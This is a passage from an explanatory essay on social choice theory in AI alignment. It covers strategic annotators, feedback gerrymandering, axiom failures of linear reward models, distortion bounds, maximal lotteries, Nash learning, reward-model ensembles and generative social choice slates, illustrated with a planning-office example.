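In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that two training methods designed for annotators with different preferences both reward this sort of lie. For one of the methods, they constructed a case where a single annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about, and the trained policy ends up almost worthless to the group.

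A training method is strategy-proof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k annotators, any strategy-proof method delivers at most 1/k of the achievable total welfare in the worst case. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which says that a strategy-proof rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. The first kind of rule does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second does badly when both options are poor.

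One proposed compromise applies to reward models that score a response by weighting its features. It estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, because a median is harder to manipulate than an average. Annotators still have some incentive to lie because the estimates are uncertain, but this incentive shrinks as each annotator judges more pairs. The method requires a record of which annotator gave each answer, and it assumes the policy can adjust each feature independently.

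*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a more favourable conclusion about ordinary training. It shows that pooling everyone's labels is strategy-proof under three conditions. People must answer without random error, their preferences must be weighted sums of the features used in training, and the deployed model must face the same choices as the annotators and pick each response with the probability that the reward model predicts. Suppose the planning office's chatbot chooses between random pairs of the three responses in this way. With honest rankings, it gives A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. If the two residents lie, A stays at 40%, but B, their second choice, falls to 33% and C, their last, rises to 27%, so lying leaves them worse off.

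The lie therefore helps the liar only if the developer uses the scores to pick a single winner, or nearly so. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the developer looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward, which is closer to how developers use reward models.

Whoever collects the feedback can also steer the result by choosing who rates what, even when every annotator is honest. For *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used existing safety ratings of chatbot responses to simulate a study in which 104 people each rated three of 104 responses. They predicted from people's earlier ratings who would call which response unsafe, then assigned raters accordingly. Each person still rated three responses, and each response had the same number of raters of each gender. In one version, a small language model trained on the ratings flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe,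 compared with 16% when assignments ignored past ratings. The effect varied a lot, and in another version the figures were 5% and 0%. When people rated hazards in road videos, targeted assignment could raise or lower the scores by about 3.5 points out of 100.

A developer can limit this by setting some assignments with a rule that ignores past ratings. In the video study, this brought the models steered in opposite directions closer together. But an auditor who checks only how many people took part, and from which groups, would miss the manipulation.

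### How a unanimous preference can lose

The match with Borda depends on training being able to give each response any score. Real reward models compute scores from parameters that all responses share, because they must score responses that nobody has judged. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can break unanimity when rewards are linear, meaning weighted sums of a response's features, like the scoring formulas in the food rescue project. A response can then score lower than one that everybody likes less, which no standard voting rule allows.

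The failure can occur with only four responses. Suppose two annotators care only about helpfulness and a third cares only about caution.

| Response | Helpfulness | Caution | Borda points | Fitted linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 5 | −0.008 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 10 | −30 | 5 | 0.47 |
| S | 60 | −40 | 6 | 0.88 |

P is slightly more helpful and slightly more cautious than Q, so all three annotators prefer it. If each response could be scored independently, P would score well above Q. But the linear reward that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss has a weight of 0.0054 on helpfulness and −0.0138 on caution, so it ranks Q above P.

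The annotators split 2 to 1 on each of the other five pairs, always in favour of the more helpful and less cautious response. The loss on such a pair is lowest when the scores differ by about 0.69, which predicts a two-thirds majority. Helpfulness alone can't produce five gaps of roughly that size, because a weight large enough to separate R from P, which are 9 points apart in helpfulness, would put S much too far ahead of Q, which is 60 points behind. A negative weight on caution evens out the gaps. P and Q differ by only one point on each feature, so weights this small give them almost equal scores, and ranking them correctly would hardly reduce the loss.

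Ge and colleagues proved that the problem affects every loss function of the usual convex shape. (Their printed proof contains an incorrect value, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that it can be corrected.) Taking majority votes first doesn't help, because any linear rule based only on majorities must also violate unanimity in some cases. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. In the example this gives S, R, P, Q, the order of helpfulness alone. P is back above Q, but the annotator who cares about caution has no influence on the rest of the ranking.

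Unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width and limits on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that it also holds for transformers, the networks behind language models. Their counterexamples use more responses for larger models, from 4 for a linear reward to 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. A large enough model could fit any particular set of comparisons, but no fixed size guarantees unanimity for every set.

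Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward respects unanimity if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Real data won't meet this condition exactly, but a developer can at least rescale the differences to the same length. In the example, rescaling makes both weights positive, at about 1.45 for helpfulness and 0.32 for caution, and P then scores higher than Q.

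Nasipuri and colleagues instead keep the data and adjust each response's linear score only as much as the axioms require. New responses have no such adjustments, so they also train the linear part to break the axioms less often. On real deliberation data, the linear part had 16% fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than a linear Bradley–Terry reward.

### Which axioms matter for a deployed model

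Robustness to clones probably matters most day to day, because a chatbot's answers come in so many near-identical versions. Unanimity matters more when there are few voters, since hundreds of annotators rarely all agree. Some developers have a model judge responses against a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. With two or three such voters, unanimity is common, and a violation means that the reward model prefers a response that is worse on every principle.

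It is less clear that a reward should always agree with the majority. An axiom called pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow majority comparisons whenever those form a consistent ranking. In the planning office's example, A would have to finish ahead of B. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward can violate this axiom even with perfectly balanced data, but they doubt that the axiom is desirable in this setting. If the annotators form two camps, the axiom makes the reward follow the larger camp entirely, even at 51% support, and a developer might reasonably prefer a compromise.

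How much strategy-proofness matters depends on who the annotators are. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to lie strategically about B, but a campaign group in a public consultation might do so, and software representatives could do it on behalf of thousands of people at once.

None of these axioms helps if the labels aren't real preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the text people had chosen for the one they had rejected, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted the training labels of small reward models. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the models' measured accuracy barely changed, so a developer who relies on that standard figure could easily miss the problem. When half the labels were wrong, picking the highest-scoring response was no better than picking at random.

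### From a sound reward to a narrow policy

Even a reward model that passes all these tests can produce a one-sided chatbot. The axioms concern the order of the scores, while users see the policy, the probabilities with which the chatbot gives each response. Under ideal conditions, Halpern and colleagues give the trained policy as:

π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here π_base is the policy before this stage of training, β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

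As in the earlier example of a 70–30 split, a high β can nearly eliminate the minority's answer even when the reward model has made no mistake. Researchers call this preference collapse. The result also depends on how often the chatbot gives each answer to begin with. If the office offers only A and B, and the chatbot starts out giving them equally often, a β of 1 reproduces the residents' 60–40 split. If the chatbot starts out giving A 90% of the time, the same β raises that to 93%.

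Majority labels make the collapse worse. Every label then favours A over B, so a 60–40 split produces the same data as complete agreement. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, and A can end up with nearly all the probability at any β.

The favoured view is not always the majority's. When all three responses are available and β is 10, the chatbot gives B over 95% of the time and A less than 5%, even though three of the five residents like A best.

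Lowering β brings back A, but also worse answers. With a β of 1, the chatbot gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, even though all five residents prefer B to C. A response can score below B because some people disagree with it or because everyone thinks it is worse, and a single score doesn't distinguish between the two. No setting of β can therefore keep the first kind of response while excluding the second.

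## What comparisons leave out about strength of preference

A comparison records which of two options someone prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose the planning office asks residents to choose between a new street plan, Y, and the street as it is, Z. Each resident privately values both options on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal). In City 1, a narrow majority finds the new paving slightly prettier, while everyone else would lose the parking space they depend on. In City 2, everyone cares moderately about the choice.

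| | Prefer Y | Prefer Z | Votes for Y | Average advantage of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 51%, by 0.01 | 49%, by 0.9 | 51% | −0.436 |
| City 2 | 51%, by 0.5 | 49%, by 0.5 | 51% | +0.01 |

If welfare means the average value people get, Z is much better in City 1 and Y is slightly better in City 2. The votes are identical, so a rule that uses only votes must pick the same option in both cities, and that option will be the worse one in one of them, no matter how many residents are asked.

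This assumes that people always choose the option they prefer. In practice they waver when two options seem about equally good, and their wavering reveals something about strength. A common assumption is that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(person chooses Y over Z) = σ(η × (value of Y − value of Z))

The parameter η measures how sharply choices follow preferences. At 0, people choose at random, and at very high values they always choose what they prefer. If η is 4.6, someone picks a worthless option over an ideal one 1% of the time. The majority in City 1 then chooses almost at random, while the minority nearly always picks Z, so Y gets 27% of the votes there, compared with 51% in City 2. A developer who discards inconsistent annotators to clean up the data may therefore lose evidence of how much people care.

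Comparisons give incomplete evidence about strength of preference because the curve relating that strength to the probability of choosing an option flattens. With η at 4.6, someone who prefers Y by 0.5 chooses it 91% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 1 chooses it 99% of the time. The second preference is twice as strong but has only slightly more effect on the vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that, unless the curve is a straight line, there are always two populations with the same vote shares but different welfare.

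### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, a concept from voting theory. For a rule f that sees an unlimited number of comparisons:

distortion(f) = max over populations of (average value of the best option / average value that f delivers)

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, people get half of what they could have had.

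Some distortion is unavoidable if each person answers only one question. Suppose the office has many street plans, and one of them, A, keeps a drop-off bay that 10.45% of residents depend on. These residents value A at 1 and the other plans at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and each of the other plans at 0.05. With η at 4.6, residents who depend on the bay choose A over any other plan 99% of the time, and everyone else does so 44% of the time, so A is chosen 50% of the time overall. Nobody has a preference between the other plans, so those comparisons also split evenly. Because every comparison is a tie, a rule can find A only by luck. But A is worth 0.104 on average and each of the others only 0.045, so a rule that misses A loses more than half of the achievable welfare.

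Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many options. The table shows what this means for three values of η, alongside their upper bound for the Borda count.

| η | Chance of choosing a worthless option over an ideal one | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
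|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The distortion guarantee gets worse as people become more decisive, because decisive people answer the same way whether they care a little or a lot. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no rule that picks a single winner has bounded distortion if people always give the same answer to the same comparison and there are no limits on their values. With many voters, the best lottery picks an option at random, regardless of the votes.

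### Why standard training does worse

Standard reward learning ranks responses by their Borda scores, so a chatbot trained without a penalty for drifting from its starting point gives only the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is always worse than the best possible guarantee, and at least about twice as bad for large η. The same result applies to public leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes.

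With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with η, because the reward model best fits the comparisons it sees most often, and these may involve responses that the chatbot will hardly ever give. Suppose 96% of people value response A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value only B, at 1. Of the responses drawn for comparison, 98% are C. With η at 4.6, A beats C 4.4% of the time and B beats C 4.9% of the time, because the 4% who value B almost always choose it over C. People who compare A and B directly choose A 69% of the time, but these comparisons are so rare that the reward model still scores B above A. If the chatbot almost never gave C to begin with and the penalty keeps it that way, training leads it to give B, which is worth 0.04 on average, rather than A, which is worth 0.19.

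This example depends on annotators comparing responses that the chatbot seldom produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared responses come from the chatbot's own starting policy. They also show that the distortion can grow without limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

### Choosing by lottery

A voting rule called maximal lotteries has the best possible guarantee. It treats the decision as a game between two players, each of whom picks a probability distribution over the responses and draws one response from it. Each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a distribution whose average payoff is at least zero against any distribution the opponent picks.

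In the three-voter cycle, every majority is 2 to 1. Each win is therefore worth 1/3, and the payoffs are:

| Your response | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| C | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. The lottery avoids losing to an opponent who always plays A only if c is at least b. Against B, a must be at least c, and against C, b must be at least a. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each response gets one third.

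When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the maximal lottery gives the options unequal probabilities. In the earlier cycle with nine agents, where the Schulze method picked A, the lottery selects A with probability 5/9, C with 3/9 and B with 1/9.

If one response beats every other, the maximal lottery always chooses it, even if each majority is only 51%, so the rule does not provide proportional representation. In the example with five residents, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so the chatbot would always answer A, and the two residents who rank A last would never see the answer they prefer. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

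Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a chatbot. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and they use its predictions directly rather than converting them into a single score for each response. The chatbot's responses are compared with responses from versions of itself, and training rewards those predicted to win. The goal is an equilibrium, where no other policy would beat the chatbot's on average.

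Gölz and colleagues prove in a few steps that this attains the best possible guarantee. Both players have the same choices, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy with the highest welfare. Two straight lines then turn this win rate into a statement about welfare. The curve σ(η × difference) is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/4. A line from there to the curve's value at a difference of 1 has a lower slope, η × ℓ, where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2) / η. Since the curve lies between the two lines, a win rate of at least one half implies that

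0 ≤ (1/4) × W(equilibrium) − ℓ × W(best)

where W is average value. The best policy is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times as good as the equilibrium, which is 2.34 when η is 4.6. The guarantee still holds with a limit on how far the chatbot may drift, as long as the comparison is with the best policy within that limit.

### What a lottery costs

Under a lottery, two residents who ask the same question can get different answers by chance, and so can one resident who asks twice. A lottery can also produce lower average welfare than answers tailored to each user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any lottery that is the same for everyone yields an average of 1/2. A chatbot that tailored its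 response to each user's type could give everyone their favourite, for an average of 1.

They propose a training method that gives different lotteries to different groups, such as older users or parents. The groups may overlap, which makes the problem hard because someone in two groups can get only one lottery. The method keeps a separate lottery for each group, blends the lotteries of a user's groups, and updates all of them after each of that user's comparisons. It needs one comparison per person and matches the best possible guarantee for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the chatbot is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

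Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population, and 1.12 when coffee was served at random. So Nash learning served its worst-off group less well than random choice did, even though it has an optimal guarantee for the population. But a chatbot that uses Brodkey and colleagues' method gives people different answers because of their age or whether they have children, and some users may like that less than leaving the answer to chance.

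### Who gains and who loses

Average welfare ignores how the benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian objective should favour the first. Nash welfare does this by multiplying people's values instead of adding them, so two people with 2 each count for 4, while one with 3 and one with 1 count for 3. Another option is to subtract a penalty for inequality:

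adjusted welfare = average value − α × standard deviation of values

One comparison per person isn't enough for either objective, because an even split could mean that nobody cares or that two camps strongly disagree. Suppose street plans differ only in pedestrian space and greenery. In City 3, half the residents want more pedestrian space, half want less, and nobody cares about greenery. In City 4, residents are split the same way over greenery, and nobody cares about pedestrian space. If each resident answers one question, every comparison splits 50–50 in both cities. Yet a large new pedestrian area would delight half of City 3's residents and upset the other half, while residents of City 4 would be indifferent.

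The office can tell the cities apart by asking each resident a second question. It asks about two plans that both add a lot of pedestrian space, but one also adds a little greenery and the other removes a little. Each resident of City 3 gives the same answer to both questions, while each resident of City 4 accepts one plan and rejects the other.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that when people's values are weighted sums of known features, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. They show the same for a single question asking each person whether they strongly prefer one option.

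They also prove that one comparison per person is enough to maximise average welfare. This seems to contradict the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues let the office ask about any combination of features, and they give everyone's weights the same overall size, whereas Gölz and colleagues allow some people to care little about everything. If everyone's weights have the same overall size, someone who hardly cares about pedestrian space must care about something else, and the office can learn what by asking enough varied questions across the population.

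### Asking richer questions

Asking each person more questions helps only if the rule takes into account which answers came from the same person. Suppose the office asks every resident to compare plan A, the one with the drop-off bay, with two other plans. About 28% choose A both times, because the people who depend on the bay nearly always do. For any other plan, about 25% would choose it both times (if each resident's two answers are independent once their values are fixed). That difference would identify A, but the Borda count and maximal lotteries can't use it because they pool all the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still applies to these rules however many questions each person answers.

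Asking the same person the same question several times measures strength of preference more directly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeats it takes to rank options by average value. The obvious method estimates each person's strength of preference from how often they choose each option, caps the estimate at 1, the largest possible difference, and averages the estimates across people. The cap introduces a bias because estimates of very strong preferences can be too low but never too high, and adding more people doesn't remove it. The number of repeats this method needs grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two options.

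One of their better methods uses a different estimate for someone who chooses an option W times out of d:

strength = (H(W) − H(d − W)) / η, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

For someone who chooses Y three times out of four, the estimate is (1.83 − 1) / 4.6, or about 0.18. Its bias shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so the number needed grows only with log(1/Δ). Reducing the gap Δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of repeats needed, while the obvious method would need about 10,000 times as many. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this growth in the worst case, although a method that varies the number of repeats at random needs only a constant number on average.

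Asking people to repeat a comparison is expensive, and they may remember their earlier answers, which breaks the assumption that each answer is independent. One leaderboard's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even one repeat is useful, though. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that repeats by the same annotator reveal how much disagreement is lasting and how much is momentary. A third possibility is that annotators had no preference but were required to pick, which can be detected by letting them decline to choose.

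Asking people to pick the best of three options can show how their values for different options are related. Suppose A and B are similar car-free plans and C keeps the streets open to cars. Half the residents prefer both car-free plans to C, the other half prefer C to both, and each half is evenly divided between A and B. All three pairs then split 50–50, just as they would if people's values for the three plans were unrelated. When residents pick the best of three, however, half choose C and a quarter choose each car-free plan, whereas unrelated values would give each plan a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-three choices are enough to learn these relationships if people's values follow a normal distribution, but pairwise comparisons are never enough.

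Developers can also use information that is easy to collect. Halpern and colleagues mention the time a person takes to answer, which can carry information about strength. A slow answer might indicate a close call, but it might also come from a slow reader or a long response. Some datasets include strength labels. In HelpSteer3, for example, annotators rate each preference from 1 to 3 in either direction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests these labels by checking whether strong ratings from some annotators predict which response another will prefer. The results suggest that the labels carry information, but they don't establish that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, which developers assume when they add up the labels.

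### Could a model supply the missing strengths?

A language model can rate options as easily as it can choose between them, so the office could ask it how much each simulated resident would value each plan. Brodkey and colleagues did something similar in a second experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined these ratings to create 1,497 simulated respondents, whose ratings they treated as true values. Their method again did better than Nash learning for the worst-served group, with a distortion of 1.07 compared with 1.36. This is evidence about the training method, but it doesn't show that real people with those backgrounds would give the same ratings.

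The evidence on how well AI predicts strength of preference is mostly indirect, and it is more encouraging for averages than for individuals. GPT-5.4 roughly reproduced Americans' average trade-off between income and a longer life, but its simulated Singaporeans differed from one another far less than real ones do.

To maximise average welfare, the office needs only the average strength to be right. If a model's estimate were off by 0.4 standard deviations, as GPT-5.4's average answers were in Singapore, the error would be about 0.2 in both City 1 and City 2. Z would still come out well ahead in City 1, where its true advantage is 0.436. In City 2, the estimate would be useless because the error is much larger than Y's lead of 0.01. Simulated strengths may therefore help most when a bare majority hardly cares and a large minority cares a lot. Egalitarian objectives depend on the spread of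 strengths, which simulations lose, so a model could easily make a divisive plan look harmless.

### Comparing one person's strength with another's

Even perfect data on everyone's choices wouldn't show that one person cares more than another. Suppose one resident has an η of 2 and prefers Y by 0.5, while another has an η of 5 and prefers it by 0.2. Both choose Y 73% of the time, because choices depend only on the product of the two numbers. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by giving everybody the same η, as do Brodkey and colleagues and Aiyer and Shao. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that existing training methods usually make the same assumption. That assumption in effect treats a person who wavers as someone who cares less, which is unfair to a resident who cares deeply but finds the plans hard to compare.

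Ratings don't settle how strong a preference is either, because one resident's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the same paintings both by rating them and by comparing them in pairs. The paper treats differences in how experts use the rating scale as a known problem, and it describes the units of a ranking built from pairs as arbitrary.

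One fix is to rescale everyone's preferences so that their worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1, but with only two options, every preference then has a strength of exactly 1, and maximising average welfare is the same as majority rule. City 1 would choose Y, and each of the 49% who lose their parking would count for no more than someone who likes the paving. Leaving the scales alone lets strong feelings count, but it also rewards anyone who exaggerates. Sen argues that strengths are useful only if they can be compared between people, so the office has to make a moral choice about how to compare them.

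If one model rates the plans for all the residents, the model makes this choice, because it sets the scale used for every rating. If it puts a shopkeeper's lost trade at 0.4 and a disabled resident's longer walk at 0.6, the office can't check that comparison against either person's choices, since each has only chosen for themselves. The office could instead ask a sample of residents which loss is worse and by how much, and publish the answers with the plan.

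## Mechanisms that keep several positions instead of one

In the three-voter cycle, two thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce this. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a gap of 0.69 between two scores. If A scores 0.69 more than B, and B scores 0.69 more than C, then A scores 1.39 more than C, which predicts that 80% of voters prefer A to C, when only a third do. The best-fitting scores are all equal, and they predict an even split on each pair.

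Three reward models can represent a cycle in majority preferences, which a single reward model can't. If each copies one voter's ranking and all three have equal weight, two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, just as the voters do. When one option beats every other option by majority, a set of reward models also keeps the minority's view, while a maximal lottery does not.

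### Reward models that disagree in the right proportions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, turn this idea into a training goal. They use an ensemble, a set of reward models r₁ to rₖ with weights α₁ to αₖ that add up to 1. For any two responses y and z, the ensemble's predicted support for y is the total weight of the models that score y higher:

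p̂(y over z) = sum of αⱼ over all models j with rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(z)

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated to within ε if the squared difference between p̂ and the true share of people who prefer y is at most ε when averaged over prompts and over pairs of responses the chatbot would give before this training.

A small ensemble is always enough, for the same reason that a small poll can be. Suppose k annotators are chosen at random and each one's complete preferences are available as a reward model. If a share p of the population prefers y, the squared error of the sample's share averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one ensemble of k models must do as well as this average. An ensemble of 25 reward models is therefore enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points (an ε of 0.01), and 100 are enough for 5 points, however many annotators or responses there are.

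The proof shows that such an ensemble exists, but nobody has the annotators' complete preferences to build it from. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with every vote share known. They instead build an ensemble by adding one model at a time. The first model trains on the vote shares, not on majority labels. If it favours a response that only 60% of people prefer, it overstates support by 40 points. The second model trains on that error, which pushes it towards the other response. After each addition, the method adjusts the weights of all the models in the ensemble.

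They tested this on four datasets with up to eight reward models, all built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Ensembles of two to four models already had a lower error than any single model that always predicts a unanimous vote, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently, so they weren't near-copies. However, a model that always predicts a unanimous vote is a weak baseline. On a 60–40 split, it is off by at least 40 points, while a single Bradley–Terry score can predict 60% and be exactly right. The vote shares are also rough, because two of the datasets have only about four annotators per comparison and another uses models as annotators.

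Matching every pairwise share still doesn't reveal what whole people think. Suppose half of one city's residents rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A, while in a second city all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both cities, so an ensemble with one model for each of the first city's two rankings is perfectly calibrated for both. Yet B is the favourite of a third of the second city, and neither model would ever put it first. Simulated respondents had a similar problem when each answer had the right share but the combinations matched nobody. (The three-voter cycle is an exception, because only one mixture of rankings fits its shares.)

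Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any calibrated ensemble, without trying to reconstruct the groups behind the votes. Such an ensemble could contain a model with extreme views. They prove that a developer can remove the worst outliers, but their guarantee allows a large increase in error. For example, a developer might remove every model whose rate of disagreement with people is higher than five times the best possible model's rate plus 6 points. This could raise a typical error of 1 point to 26 points.

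### A slate of statements

An ensemble of reward models stays out of sight, and users see only the answers. Another approach gives readers the disagreement itself, as a short list of statements that together represent a population. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model for two jobs: predicting how strongly each participant would agree with any statement, and writing new statements that a given group should like. A simple algorithm does the rest. With 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

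1. The language model looks for a statement that 20 of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. The algorithm assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the process with everyone else until the slate has five statements.

The aim is justified representation, an axiom from the theory of committee elections. If 100 people share five statements, any 20 people with a common view have a claim to one of them. Fish and colleagues use a stricter version, balanced justified representation, in which each statement must stand for an equal share of the population. A slate W satisfies it if there is a way to assign 20 people to each statement so that no group S, alternative statement a and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

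- S has at least 20 members.
- Everyone in S would rate a at θ or higher.
- Everyone in S rates their assigned statement below θ.

The alternative can be any statement someone could write, including ones nobody has thought of. The algorithm meets this demand if the language model does both jobs perfectly. Suppose 20 residents would all rate some statement about bike lanes 5 out of 6. Until the algorithm sets the first of them aside, it could still choose that statement and give 20 people a 5. Because it picks the best statement available, that first resident gets a statement they would rate at least 5.

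This guarantee is weak because it covers only one of the 20. The other 19 could dislike their statements, and the axiom would still hold. Balance matters more to readers of the slate. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite opinion. A slate with one statement for each side would suit everybody, but a reader would think the group was evenly divided. Their version of the axiom gives the majority's opinion nine tenths of the slate's total length.

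### The abortion trial

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the method using 100 US residents' views on abortion. The participants, chosen to reflect the country's gender balance and 2020 vote, explained their views in their own words and rated five example statements. The language model, GPT-4o, was poor at identifying groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used clustering software to find the groups and had the model write a statement for each.

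The resulting slate had three clearly pro-choice statements and one pro-life statement. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 US residents then rated all five. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 54 said their statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently". Only one person felt less than "well" represented.

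Those 84 people are good evidence that five statements can cover most of what a country thinks about abortion, but not that the algorithm was responsible. When GPT-4o wrote a slate from the participants' answers in a single step, 78 of the same 100 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The algorithm's slate did better in a second comparison. The researchers looked for the largest group whose members would all rate a statement from the other slate at or above some level and their own statement below it. That group had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the single-step slate, while breaking the axiom would take 20. The comparison tested each slate against only five alternative statements, so it can't show that the axiom held.

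The result is more impressive because the people who rated the slate had not contributed to it. The planning office could similarly write a slate from the residents who took part and ask a sample of the others whether it represents them.

### What prediction errors do to the guarantee

Language models make errors in both jobs. In the abortion data, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, GPT-4o ordered them correctly 87% of the time. The original guarantee doesn't hold with errors like these, so Boehmer and colleagues designed a process that searches more thoroughly and worked out how much of the guarantee still holds.

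Suppose each predicted rating can be off by up to β points. A new statement can also fall δ points short of the best one that someone could have written, and may win only a share γ of its supporters. Boehmer and colleagues prove that their process weakens the guarantee in two ways:

- A group needs to be 1/γ times as large before it has a claim.
- Its members have a claim only if they all rate their assigned statements more than 2β + δ points below the one they want.

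The prediction error counts twice because the model can underrate the statement a group wants and overrate the one it gets. If β and δ are both 1 and γ is 0.8, a group needs 25 members instead of 20. Even if all 25 would give some statement a 6, the process guarantees only that one of them gets a statement worth at least 3. A further penalty applies if the model tends to write shorter statements than it could. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, since Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no process can improve on 2β + δ.

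In this theorem, β is the largest error for any person and any statement, while 0.93 was only the average. Applied strictly, the theorem would have guaranteed the abortion participants very little. Actual performance should usually be better than the worst case, and in simulations it was much better. But the simulated people had random opinions, so the simulations included no large blocs like the men whom language models misjudged in the election replays.

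Boehmer and colleagues also wrote a 164-word slate from the comments of 41 people in a consultation in Bowling Green. It scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step. They found a violation of the axiom with 5% of the alternative statements they tried, compared with 13% for the one-step slate. GPT-4o supplied the ratings in this test instead of residents, using a different prompt from the one that helped write the slate.

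Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Participants vote on the finished slate and on statements by other participants, and organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a group with a valid complaint. This would catch a bad slate as long as some participant had written down what the neglected group wanted.

### Juries that can change

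People's views also change, and retraining a large model each time is expensive. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, May 2026) proposes a cheaper, three-stage way to keep up with these changes.

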